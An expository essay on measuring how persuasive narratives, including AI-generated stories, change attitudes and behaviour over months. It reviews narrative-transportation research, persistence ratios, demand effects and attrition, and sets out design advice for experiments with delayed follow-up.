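# Measuring long-run attitude change caused by persuasive AI-generated narratives

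## Stories, attitudes and what counts as a lasting change

Narrative persuasion is the influence of stories on what people believe, favour and do. Psychologists and communication researchers have run many experiments on it since the 1990s, nearly all using stories written by people. Language models now write stories too, and governments, companies and campaigners could use these stories to persuade. It is hard to measure whether such a story still affects its readers months or years later, and whether it shifts public opinion, mostly for reasons that also apply to human-written stories.

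People credit some stories with influencing whole nations over years, usually citing *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel of 1852. *Stories in Action* (Walsh, Vaida and colleagues, 2023) describes how Brazilian soap operas showed very small families for decades, while the country's fertility fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. It summarises a study by La Ferrara and her colleagues, who used the uneven spread of the broadcaster's signal to estimate that the soap operas lowered fertility by about 7 percent. That was a modest part of the overall decline, and it took years of evening viewing.

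Most experiments on stories measure effects immediately or shortly after exposure, according to *Narrative Transportation*, a review of the field by Green and Appel (2024). For example, in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) had 97 undergraduates read a nine-page story and answer questions straight afterwards. For *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) searched for experiments that compared a single story with a non-story message and questioned people both immediately and later. They found 14, none of which followed people for more than 180 days.

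### What a story can change

A narrative, or story, is an account of connected events with characters, a beginning, a middle and an end. It may be fiction or fact. The events have to hang together causally, and texts do this to varying degrees. Walsh and colleagues give the example of John, who is out of milk and goes to the store to buy some. There is an agent, an event and a cause, and it is barely a story. If John walks into an armed robbery at the store, it becomes one. (Political commentators also speak of "the narrative on immigration", meaning a general way of framing the subject. Experiments on stories do not test that.)

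A short story about a girl who waits eleven months for a kidney, and gets one from a stranger who had signed the donor register, could change a reader's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A belief is something a person holds to be true, for instance that doctors try less hard to save registered donors. A reader may drop that belief after the story. An attitude is how favourably a person judges a group, policy or thing, and here it could be measured by a rating of organ donation from 0 to 100. An intention is a plan to act, such as signing the register this month. Behaviour is the act itself, which a researcher could check in the register without asking the reader.

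One of these outcomes can change without the others. A reader may warm to donation without learning any facts, or intend to sign up and never do it. Zebregs and colleagues found in a 2015 meta-analysis, which Green and Appel summarise, that statistical evidence had the stronger influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had the stronger influence on intentions. Whether stories persuade better than facts therefore depends on the outcome measured. Behaviour also takes time, and the immediate comparisons that Oschatz and Marker collected cover beliefs, attitudes and intentions but not behaviour.

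Measuring change requires a comparison, so researchers usually give one group the persuasive story and another a control story on an unrelated subject. The immediate effect is the difference between the two groups' attitudes in the same session as the reading. The delayed effect is that difference measured days, months or years later. Some participants never return for the later measurement, a loss called attrition. When researchers cannot assign the story at random, they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which circumstances determine who encounters the story, as the spread of the television signal did in Brazil.

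### Why a story might work differently from an argument

Someone who dislikes the conclusion of an argument can attack the reasons for it, which psychologists call counterarguing. A story about a kidney patient contains few stated reasons to attack, and a reader who wants to know how it ends may not want to look for them.

The main theory of this difference starts from the psychologist Richard Gerrig's 1993 comparison of a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses access to parts of it, and comes back somewhat changed. Green and Brock built on this comparison with a questionnaire that measures the reader's absorption, which they call transportation. They define it as a melding of attention, imagery and feeling, all focused on the events of the story. The questionnaire has 15 items, such as whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered. Readers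 answer each item on a seven-point scale, so totals run from 15 to 105.

They proposed that transportation persuades by making readers less able or less willing to dispute what the story implies, by making the events feel more like personal experience, and by attaching readers to characters whose views then carry weight. In their first experiment, the students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. More absorbed readers thought such violence was more frequent. They also tended to favour tighter supervision of psychiatric patients, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Presenting the text as a news report or as fiction made no difference to how absorbed readers were.

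Everyone in that experiment had read the murder story, so the comparison is between more and less absorbed readers. People who already feared violence may have become more absorbed. Green and Brock checked this with 50 other students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and found that prior beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment, they lowered absorption by telling some readers to watch for words too hard for a ten-year-old, and agreement with the story fell as well. Green and Appel conclude from this and similar studies that instructions can reduce absorption but have not raised it above its ordinary level.

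The evidence on counterarguing is fairly good. Ratcliff and Sun, in a 2020 meta-analysis that Green and Appel cite, found that stories provoked less resistance than other messages, even when the intent to persuade was obvious. However, Krause and Rucker found that stories reduce the attention people pay to arguments in general, which helps a persuader with weak arguments and may hurt one with strong arguments.

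Readers also identify with characters, which means they temporarily take on a character's perspective and goals. Identification can make readers' attitudes more moderate or more extreme. Cohen and colleagues had students in Israel read a story in which two characters disagree about political demonstrations on campus. Readers became more moderate if they identified with the character on the other side and more extreme if they identified with the one on their own side.

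Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, fitted these ideas into an older theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. In that model, people who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on superficial cues. How much a person cares about the topic matters a great deal. In Slater and Rouner's extended version, a story's influence should depend largely on readers' absorption in it and response to its characters, and less on their prior involvement with the topic. Both absorption and response to characters should suppress counterarguing when the story's implied message runs against the reader's views.

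Slater, Rouner and Long (2006) tested this in *Television Dramas and Support for Controversial Public Policies* by randomly assigning 178 students to watch one of two television dramas, each about 35 minutes long. One was a murder case from *Law and Order* involving the death penalty, and the other followed an elderly woman who loses her home after her female partner dies. Each drama served as the control for the other. The murder drama raised support for the death penalty, and among its viewers political ideology no longer predicted that support, which is roughly what the extended model implies. The other drama did not change support for gay marriage. The students reported their political ideology before viewing and answered the policy questions immediately afterwards.

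Some studies find no effect. Nera and colleagues showed people an episode of *The X-Files* about a global conspiracy and found no increase in conspiracy beliefs. Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, objects that the study did not measure participants' prior beliefs, so the group that answered before viewing may already have been more conspiracy-minded. That possibility makes the result uninformative, but it is not evidence that the episode persuaded anybody.

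### Four courses over time

Suppose the kidney story raises its readers' average rating of organ donation by 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that read a control story. At least four things could happen next, but a study that ends at this point wouldn't measure them.

The effect may decay to nothing, say to 3 points after a week and to 0 after a month. Oschatz and Marker suggest this could happen because people meet new messages every day, which overlay the old ones. The elaboration likelihood model provides another reason. Under this model, change lasts when people have thought the arguments through, and absorbed readers are supposed to do less of that. The same mechanism that gives a story its early advantage could therefore make its effect short-lived. A 2018 experiment by Komori is consistent with this. Participants got one side of an issue and, two weeks later, the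 other side, and the people most prone to absorption were the most likely to change their minds again.

The effect may instead fall from 10 points to, say, 4 and then level off, so that it is still 4 points a year later. The persistence ratio, which is the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect, is then 4/10, or 0.4. Researchers should estimate both effects in the same people, since those who come back may differ from those who drop out.

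The effect may also grow after exposure, which researchers call an absolute sleeper effect. If it grows from 10 points to 13, the persistence ratio is 1.3. Appel and Richter reported growth of this kind for a fictional story in 2007. A plausible explanation is that people keep thinking about the characters after finishing a story, imagine other endings, talk about it and notice related news. Stories are also easier to recall than expository text, according to a meta-analysis by Mar and colleagues.

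Finally, effects may accumulate over many stories. The cumulative effect is the total change from all the exposures, after allowing for what fades between them, and it depends heavily on how the fading works. Say each weekly story adds 10 points and 40 percent of whatever is there survives until the next one. The total just after each story is then 10, 14, 15.6 and so on, following the formula

10 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ) / (1 − 0.4)

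for n stories. It never passes 16.7 points, however many stories a person reads. But if each story leaves a permanent 4 points and only the other 6 fade, ten stories leave 40 points behind, and the total keeps rising until it nears the end of the scale. A follow-up one week after a single story would show 4 points in both cases.

The central claim of cultivation theory, a tradition of research on television, is that people who watch a lot come to believe ideas that recur across many programmes. Heavy viewers do tend to overestimate how common violence is, but they may differ from light viewers in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. Green and Appel also think that brief stories are likely to have small and fleeting effects, and that a novel or a television series has a better chance of a lasting one.

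### Points and standard deviations

Studies report these effects in two units. Research on AI persuasion mostly uses percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on a 0-to-100 attitude scale. Research on stories mostly uses the standardised effect, written d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.

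d = difference in points / standard deviation in points

Converting between percentage points and d requires knowing the standard deviation. A 5 pp effect on ratings of organ donation is a d of 0.2 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, but 0.33 if people agree more closely and the standard deviation is 15.

Green and Brock asked readers of "Murder at the Mall" two questions about psychiatric patients, each on a scale from 0 to 60, for a total out of 120. The more absorbed readers averaged 95.9 and the less absorbed 87.5, with a standard deviation of about 21. The gap is about 7 points on a 100-point scale, or a d of about 0.4. Both groups had read the story, so neither figure measures the effect of reading it.

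The comparison group matters just as much in long-run work. Oschatz and Marker's d measures a story's advantage over a non-story message such as a leaflet. If a story moves people 10 points and a leaflet moves them 8, and each effect later shrinks by 4 points, the story's advantage is still 2 points even though its own effect has shrunk by 40 percent. Researchers therefore can't calculate a story's persistence ratio from a stable advantage over leaflets. They need a comparison group that read about something else.

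### What AI generation changes

Green and Appel wrote in 2024 that research on how people respond to AI-written stories had only just started, and no published trial seems to have followed readers of AI-written fiction for months. Its lasting effects therefore have to be inferred from studies of human-written stories and of conversations with AI systems. Four differences make these inferences risky.

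Cost is one difference between AI-generated stories and traditional ones. A novel or soap opera is expensive to make, but the cost per person is low if many people read or watch it. Walsh and colleagues list this as one reason stories appeal to governments, and cite BBC Media Action, a nonprofit that reaches about 100 million people a year. A language model can produce another story at little cost, even for a single reader. Somebody could therefore read a new story every day for a year, all leaning the same way, and the stories' cumulative effect would then matter more than the effect of any one of them.

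A model can also tailor a story to its reader's age, town, job or worries. Two studies hint that this could help. Murphy and colleagues found that Mexican-American women were the most absorbed viewers of a film about cervical cancer with Latina characters. Simons and Green asked people to choose a treatment for an imaginary patient after reading stories about two earlier patients. Irrelevant matches, such as a shared hobby, drew them towards the less relevant story. Neither study involved AI or measured a lasting change, so how much tailoring adds after a year is unknown.

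The last difference is that there may be no single shared text. People who have all seen the same soap opera can talk about it, and each knows that the others have seen it too. Walsh and colleagues regard this as one of the ways stories coordinate large groups. A million private stories might not do that, and they would also be awkward to study. A researcher who tests one AI-written story has only one sample of what the model might have written, and would need many to draw conclusions about the model. Researchers also could not track the spread of a broadcast signal, as they could in Brazil, where the same programme reached some districts years before others.

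## What ratings taken right after reading can and cannot show

Researchers studying how the kidney story affected its readers can choose among several outcomes. The easiest to measure is what readers thought of the story. Asking about their attitude to organ donation, and comparing their answers with those of people who read a control story, takes more participants. Asking again months later is slow and expensive, and checking the donor register is harder still. The harder measures generally give stronger evidence of lasting change, but most researchers stop at an attitude question asked in the same session as the reading.

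### Ratings of the text

Readers can rate how good a story is, how absorbed they were in it, or how persuasive they found it. Designers of health campaigns often rely on persuasiveness ratings, showing two drafts to people from the target audience and running the one that scores higher.

In a 2018 review, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe checked this practice using 151 pairs of messages that had both ratings and a measure of which message actually persuaded people more. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of the pairs, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rankings by rating and by actual effect was −0.05. The review covers persuasive messages in general, so applying it to stories is an inference, though I see no obvious reason why ratings would predict the effects of stories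 any better.

An older meta-analysis seems to contradict this. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases, and concluded that such ratings are useful for planning campaigns. But this is a correlation between people. It means that those who rate a message highly also tend to hold the attitude it promotes. A campaign designer needs a correlation between messages, and one can be strongly positive while the other is negative. In the following invented example, three people read story A and three others read story B:

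| | Rating of A (1–10) | Attitude after A (0–100) | Rating of B (1–10) | Attitude after B (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen reader | 8 | 70 | 7 | 74 |
| Lukewarm reader | 6 | 50 | 5 | 54 |
| Sceptical reader | 4 | 30 | 3 | 34 |
| Average | 6 | 50 | 5 | 54 |

Across all six readers, the correlation between rating and attitude is 0.91. But anyone who chose the story with the higher ratings would pick story A, which leaves its readers 4 points less favourable than story B does.

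Ratings can predict what readers do later even if the story didn't influence them, because a rating depends on the reader as well as the text. A woman who has been meaning to join the organ donor register for a year will probably find a story about kidney donation convincing, and a man who distrusts hospitals probably won't. If a researcher finds six months later that people who gave high ratings joined the register more often, that doesn't show that the story had any effect, because they might have joined anyway. Scores for how absorbed readers were in the story have the same weakness.

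### Attitudes reported in the same session

A control group solves that problem. If researchers randomly choose who reads the kidney story, both groups will have about the same share of keen and sceptical readers, so a difference in average attitude is an effect of the story or of the situation in which people read it.

Ratings taken right after reading are open to what psychologists call demand effects. Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, out of politeness or a wish to be helpful. People who read a story about a girl who needs a kidney can easily guess why a questionnaire about organ donation follows. People who read a control story about a sailing trip get no such hint, so random assignment doesn't remove this bias, which usually inflates the measured immediate effect.

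Asking people directly whether a text changed their minds is even riskier. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) criticise research on AI persuasion for treating persuasion as a "single end-point", such as an attitude measured once after a message. In their study, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with an AI system about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. After each conversation, participants rated how strongly they held to their initial arguments and, separately, how much the conversation had altered their views. Conviction stayed close to its starting level, while reported opinion change moved more. People who trusted AI systems more tended to report more change. Carrillo and colleagues therefore interpret self-reported change as a sense of having been influenced, which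 may occur without a lasting change of belief.

I think that interpretation is sensible, but the study can't confirm it. Carrillo and colleagues don't describe a comparison group that had no persuasive conversations, so it's unclear how much either answer would have changed without them. They also did not question people again after a delay. The claim in their title, that only susceptible people can be persuaded, is stronger than this design supports.

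People also say they have changed their minds outside experiments, where there is no researcher to please. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a comment persuasive replies with a delta symbol and usually explains what changed. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments that tell stories earn more deltas. Seven students labelled 620 posts and comments as stories or non-stories. The researchers trained a classifier on those labels and used it to score 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015 for how story-like they were.

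A comment that was one standard deviation more story-like had 1.57 times the odds of earning a delta, after adjusting for its length and for differences between the people who wrote and received the comments. Only about one comment in 87 earns a delta, so this would raise an average comment's chance from about 1.1 percent to 1.8 percent. Comments that left readers curious about missing details did particularly well, with an odds ratio of 1.82, while more surprising comments earned slightly fewer deltas.

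The stories were not assigned at random, so a commenter who has lived through the issue under discussion may both tell a story and have better arguments. Adjusting for the commenter's usual success doesn't remove that problem. The students also often disagreed about what counted as a story. Two earlier analyses of the same forum, one by some of the same researchers, found weaker links between stories and deltas.

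Even if stories do cause deltas, the deltas don't show how much opinions changed. Each is a yes-or-no mark, so a poster who concedes a small point may look the same as one who abandons the whole opinion. The forum expects posters to engage within three hours, and Nabhani and colleagues did not measure what posters believed later or how threads affected people who read them without writing anything. People who post on ChangeMyView have also volunteered to have their views challenged, unlike most readers of a novel.

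### The same videos in two settings

*Encouraging Community Action Against Teacher Absenteeism* (Wilke, Green and Tan, 2021) tested the same story immediately after viewing and again months later. The researchers worked with local screenwriters and actors to make three short videos about teacher absenteeism in Uganda, where about 30 percent of public school teachers are absent on a given day. In the videos, a father learns that his son's teacher has been missing for weeks. Parents find another absent teacher selling soap at the market because nobody has paid him for three months. They complain together, an official confronts the principal, and the teachers return.

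In a laboratory-like test, interviewers showed videos on tablets to 689 rural Ugandans, one person at a time. Some saw videos about teacher absenteeism and the rest saw videos about domestic violence. Each person then chose between an active response to an absent teacher, such as raising the problem at a village meeting, and a passive one, such as waiting a few more days. The control group chose the active response 51 percent of the time, and the absenteeism videos raised this by 12.3 percentage points. That estimate is rough, with a standard error of 4.4 points, because the researchers assigned only 61 people to the absenteeism videos and 12 of them saw the wrong videos.

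In the much larger field test, the researchers rented video halls in 112 villages and held a free film festival over six weekends. In 48 of the villages, the absenteeism videos ran during breaks in the feature films. Interviewers visited two months after the festival with what they presented as an unrelated opinion poll, and returned to the festival-goers at eight months. Among the 1,041 festival-goers who answered both times, those in villages with the absenteeism videos chose the active response 4.2 points more often at two months (standard error 1.6) and 4.8 points more at eight months (standard error 1.7).

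The 4.2-point and 12.3-point effects come from different people in different circumstances, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that about a third of the effect survived. The festival audience was 69 percent male and saw the videos in a public hall between stretches of an action film, while people in the laboratory-like test had an interviewer beside them. Nobody measured attitudes in the video halls on the day, so the effect there may have started at 12 points and shrunk to 4, or it may have been about 4 points all along. The 8.1-point gap between the two figures also has a standard error of about 4.7 (treating the two samples as independent), so chance could account for a good part of it.

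Wilke and colleagues suspect that a demand effect from obtrusive questioning exaggerated the laboratory result, but their data give only a rough idea of its size. Festival-goers had little reason to connect a poll with something they had watched between films two months earlier, so politeness probably explains little of the 4 points. It could explain anything from none to nearly all of the other 8. To isolate the demand effect, researchers would have to randomly vary what participants believe a study is for, which neither test did.

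The effect in the field was also narrow. Viewers were no more likely than the control group to think that other parents in their village would take action or that action would work, though 77 percent of the control group already thought it would work. They were also no more likely to want extra government money spent on schools. A researcher who had asked only those questions would have concluded that the videos had no effect.

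### Behaviour

People who choose the active response in a survey have only said what they would do. Wilke and colleagues also asked about teacher absenteeism itself. Residents of treated villages did not report clearly less of it. Village health workers there were 12.4 points less likely to say that parents ever complained to them about it, which could mean that teachers were attending more or that parents were complaining less.

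In a companion project, by contrast, action changed more than attitudes. *Reducing Violence against Women in Uganda through Video Dramas* (Cooper, Green and Wilke, 2020) describes dramas shown at the same festival that encouraged people to report violence against women. Eight months later, people in the villages that saw the dramas were more willing to report it, and surveys found lower rates of violence. General attitudes, such as whether a husband has a right to beat his wife, barely changed. The rates came from survey answers, which are weaker evidence than records would be, but a study of attitudes alone would have missed what may have been the most important change.

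The most direct test of whether effects on attitudes predict effects on behaviour comes from AI conversation, so applying it to stories takes a further step. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI system talked with each participant for about seven minutes and tried to win a signature for a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of mother pigs. A control group talked with an AI system about something neutral, such as recycling. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. (These are percentages of people, so they aren't comparable with points on an attitude scale.)

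Hackenburg and colleagues then compared different versions of the conversation to see whether those that most increased support for a petition also produced the most signatures, as they should if attitudes are a good guide to behaviour. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other experiment. Neither differed significantly from zero, but with so few versions the uncertainty is large. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the 15 combinations and from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the eight strategies, so a moderate relationship is still quite possible.

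Other results from the same experiments support this separation. Attitudes moved more in versions where participants said they had learned more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15, again not significantly different from zero. Attitudes also changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' attitudes changed less only because their ratings were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this was not the full explanation. They suggest that changing people's minds and getting sympathisers to act are separate processes.

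If stories work the same way, the kidney story could increase donor registrations by prompting people who already approve of donation, with hardly any change in average attitude. But signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part. They also counted signatures in the same session as the conversation, so their experiments don't show whether the willingness to act lasted into the following week. To find evidence of lasting change, a researcher would need to record behaviour later.

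### Four errors

An attitude measured minutes after reading can be misleading about long-run change in at least four ways, and correcting one may not correct the others.

The best-known error with ratings taken right after reading is to overstate an effect that fades. How much this matters depends on when people act. A story whose effect disappears within two days is of little use to a health ministry that hopes to change habits, but the fading may not matter to a campaign that publishes the story on the eve of a vote.

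An immediate measurement can also understate effects that grow or accumulate, especially when each effect is very small. Suppose a story moves attitudes by 1 percentage point and the standard deviation is 25 points. A researcher would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual significance threshold. The 97 undergraduates in Green and Brock's first experiment would be far too few. A researcher with a normal sample would probably report no effect, which would be right for most purposes if people read one such story in their lives. But if they read one every week and each shifted their attitudes permanently by a point, the researcher would have missed a very large change.

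Researchers who question only readers will also miss any effect those readers have on other people. If a story moves each reader by 5 percentage points, and each reader then moves three friends by 1 point each, the total effect is 8 points per reader, but the questionnaire measures only 5. If some of those friends are in the control group, the measured effect can be even smaller. Wilke, Green and Cooper (2019), in *A Placebo Design to Detect Spillovers from an Education-Entertainment Experiment in Uganda*, call the lack of estimates of such spread an important gap in research on educational dramas.

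The film festival made it possible to test whether viewers influenced people who had not attended. People came for the feature films and didn't know which videos would run in the breaks, so non-viewers should have been similar in all the villages. Any difference between non-viewers in villages with and without the absenteeism videos would therefore have come from viewers. The villages were at least 4 km apart, which limited contact between them. The researchers found no difference, even among non-viewers who knew somebody who had attended, so in this case surveying only viewers would have missed nothing. But each video lasted only about four minutes, and a serial that a whole town follows for months gives people much more to talk about.

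The remaining error is to misrank texts. Take two stories with invented numbers. Story A moves readers by 6 pp and keeps 10 percent of its effect after six months, while story B moves them by 4 pp and keeps 40 percent:

A: 6 × 0.10 = 0.6 pp

B: 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 pp

Story A's effect is 1.5 times B's right after reading but little more than a third of B's six months later. The order reverses only if B's persistence ratio is more than 1.5 times A's. If both stories kept 10 percent of their immediate effects, A would still be ahead, at 0.6 against 0.4, and the immediate test would have exaggerated both lasting effects but ranked the stories correctly. Researchers therefore need to know how much persistence varies between stories, which an average persistence ratio doesn't show.

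A ranking of strategies by their effect on attitudes can also be wrong for other outcomes. Among the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, giving people facts about the issue was one of the best for changing attitudes but had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the techniques had the largest effect on signatures, at 23.7 points.

Rankings are unreliable in any case, because most versions of a message are about equally persuasive. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to use a story at all, and found small average differences. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the 2-point gap between A and B right after reading would take about 2,450 readers per story. Six months later the gap is only 1 point,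 and detecting it would take about 9,800 readers per story who are still willing to answer.

This is a particular problem for AI-written stories because a developer could have a model write a thousand versions of the kidney story, collect ratings within minutes of reading and keep the top ten. This would select for high immediate ratings, and the developer could easily discard the stories with the longest-lasting effects.

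## How to design an experiment with delayed follow-up

A researcher has to question readers again after six months to find out which version of the kidney story still has an effect. Most of the work comes before anyone reads the story, because the researcher can't fix a badly chosen comparison group or a missing first questionnaire afterward.

### Choosing the comparison

If the comparison group reads nothing, the difference between the groups includes the effect of taking part in a reading study. A control story of similar length on an unrelated topic, such as a sailing trip, removes most of that effect, so it is the usual choice for measuring persistence. To test whether the story form matters, researchers need a group that reads the same facts and reasons presented as an argument. To test whether AI authorship matters, they need a group that reads human-written stories on the same subject,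 and they need many stories of each kind. Both designs still need a control-story group, because researchers can't tell how much of either text's effect has lasted by comparing the two texts only with each other.

A control story is particularly useful when people read at home. Suppose researchers email the kidney story to 1,000 people and 250 open it. If another 1,000 people get no email, the researchers can't tell which of them would have opened one. They must compare the two full groups, and an effect of 8 points among readers becomes an average of 2 points across the group. If the second group gets the sailing story under the same subject line, the researchers can compare just the people who opened each email.

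Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, calculate how much smaller a door-to-door canvassing experiment can be when the control group has a conversation about recycling. When canvassers reach a quarter of the people they try, an experiment with no control conversation needs 16 times as many people as one that reaches everybody, compared with four times as many when there is a control conversation. The two groups must be alike at the point where researchers start counting. In the email example, they should count everyone who opened the message, because a dull control story might lose different readers halfway through than a sad one.

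Another way to save money is to have everyone read both stories, in random order, and answer after each. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that averaging the two rounds gives the right answer only if the average carryover from the first round is the same for both orders. A lasting effect breaks that condition. If the kidney story moves people by 10 points and 4 of those points remain when they read the sailing story, the difference in the second round is 6 and the two rounds average 8. The longer the effect lasts, the more this design understates it. Liu and Zhang also find that a significance test for carryover generally has less power than a test of the story's effect using the first round alone, so it is a poor safeguard.

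### Measuring attitudes beforehand

Researchers should measure participants' attitudes, for example toward organ donation, before anyone reads a narrative. Most of the variation in later answers comes from differences that existed before the study, and a baseline measurement lets researchers adjust for much of it. They can also use the baseline to check whether the participants who return for the follow-up months later had similar initial attitudes in both groups.

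However, the first questionnaire could distort the result by prompting people to think about donation, making them stick to their original answer to seem consistent, or increasing demand effects. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no significant distortion in six experiments. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a larger test with 13,163 American adults, randomly varying whether people answered the outcome question beforehand. Asking beforehand made effects slightly smaller, but Jordan and colleagues still recommend it for most purposes because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

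The experiments on baseline questions measured effects within a single survey, using treatments such as a fact about foreign aid or a change in question wording. A baseline question could distort the results differently when the treatment is a story and the follow-up comes six months later. If it shrinks the immediate and delayed effects by the same proportion, the persistence ratio (the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect) stays the same.

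Researchers can reduce the risk by separating the questionnaire from the story. Broockman and colleagues did something similar in an experiment on abortion attitudes in Los Angeles County. They recruited 1,982 registered voters to an online survey from the University of California, Berkeley, in which most questions had nothing to do with abortion. Volunteers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center then knocked on their doors and talked about either abortion or recycling. The university surveyed the people the volunteers had reached one week and five weeks after the visits.

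The abortion conversations had no detectable effect, and the confidence intervals ruled out gains of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. If repeated surveys had led people to give the answers the canvassers wanted, an effect should have appeared. This is reassuring about the canvassing design, but people would more easily connect a questionnaire with a story if the same survey company sent both. To make the connection less obvious, a researcher could present the baseline as a general opinion survey and invite the same people to a separate study about reading a week or two later.

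### Timing the follow-ups

Researchers need at least two follow-ups, because a single one can't show whether an effect is still fading or has levelled off. If a 10-point effect has shrunk to 4 points after a month, a second follow-up at six months would show almost nothing if the effect had kept fading, but 4 points if it had levelled off.

Researchers usually question the same people each time, which is cheap and lets them compare each person's answers. But someone who rated donation at 75 right after reading may remember the number a month later and repeat it, making the effect look more durable than it is. Answering the question may also prompt readers to think the story over, which would make the effect last longer, but only in people who answered a questionnaire. Broockman and colleagues warn that remembered answers could bias estimates of persistence, but note that experiments with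 long follow-ups often find rapid decay, so this bias can't be strong everywhere.

Instead of surveying the same readers repeatedly, researchers can randomly assign each reader one measurement date, such as immediately, after one month or after six months. Readers then have no earlier answer from after the story to remember. With three dates, this takes three times as many readers for the same precision at each date. Researchers also can't tell which people in the immediate group would have come back after six months, so they can't calculate the immediate and six-month effects for the same people.

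A compromise is to give everyone the baseline questionnaire, question a random half immediately after reading, and question everyone six months later. If the delayed effect is larger in the half that answered immediately, the extra questionnaire probably contributed to it. The study would have to be large, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of that size.

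### Calculating the persistence ratio

The persistence ratio is the delayed effect divided by the immediate effect, both calculated from the people who answered at both times and preferably adjusted for baseline attitudes. Suppose the immediate effect is 12 points among the 60 percent who later return and 7 points among the 40 percent who don't, for an overall average of 10. If the delayed effect is 6 points, the ratio among returners is 6/12, or 0.5. Dividing by the overall average instead would give 0.6.

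The ratio becomes very unstable when the immediate effect is small, because a small error in that effect then makes a big difference. In the following example, both studies find a ratio of 0.4, and every effect has a standard error of 1 point:

| Immediate effect | Delayed effect | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 5.2 points | 0.4 | 0.24 to 0.57 |
| 2 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 | −1.0 to 21 |

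The intervals use Fieller's method, a standard method for ratios, and treat the errors in the two effects as independent. The second study is compatible with a complete reversal of the effect, no decay, and a very large sleeper effect. For the same reason, researchers who test many stories should divide the average delayed effect by the average immediate effect. If they average the separate ratios, a few stories with immediate effects near zero can dominate the result.

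Choosing stories by their immediate effects causes another error. The top story out of fifty probably ranked first partly by chance and partly because it was persuasive, so its measured effect will tend to shrink at follow-up even if no reader forgets anything. Researchers can avoid this by retesting the chosen story on new people and using only their results to calculate the ratio of the follow-up effect to the immediate effect.

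Some researchers estimate persistence from individual changes rather than from the difference between groups. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI systems argue for one of the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. More than a month later, the difference in candidate preference between the groups was 26 percent of its original size and not significantly different from zero. Their preregistered analysis estimated how strongly people's immediate changes predicted their changes from baseline at follow-up. The slope was 0.34 (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.44), which they interpret as the share of the effect that persisted.

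In simulations by Lin and colleagues, the slope matched the true persistence and was statistically significant in 85 percent of the scenarios, while the difference between groups at follow-up was significant in only 41 percent. But these simulations assume that the ratings before and immediately after the conversation contain no random error. With random error, a slope appears even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose everyone's real attitude stays fixed and any two ratings of it correlate at 0.8. The second rating still helps to predict the third, because it adds information about the fixed attitude that the first rating missed. The slope, adjusted for baseline, is then

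0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.44

with no persuasion at all. In practice the error may be smaller, since people who answer twice within minutes may simply repeat themselves. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, and argue that confounding is unlikely over such a short interval. A group that had a neutral conversation would help to settle this, because any slope in that group would have nothing to do with persuasion. Without one, the ratio of the group differences is safer, even though it is much less precise.

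### People who don't come back

After six months, perhaps 40 percent of the readers will have stopped answering. If the same kinds of people drop out of both groups, the comparison is still fair, although it only describes people who keep answering surveys. Differential attrition, where the story itself affects who comes back, is a more serious problem. For example, squeamish readers of the kidney story might ignore the next email, which would leave the story group more favourable to donation than the control group even if the story had changed nobody's mind.

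Equal return rates don't rule out bias from dropout, because the story could drive some people away and make an equal number more interested. Researchers should therefore also compare the baseline attitudes of the people who returned in each group. Broockman and colleagues stress that this check needs baseline questions that predict the outcome well. They cite a study in which commercial and administrative data explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in people's answers about their presidential vote, far too little to show what kinds of people had dropped out.

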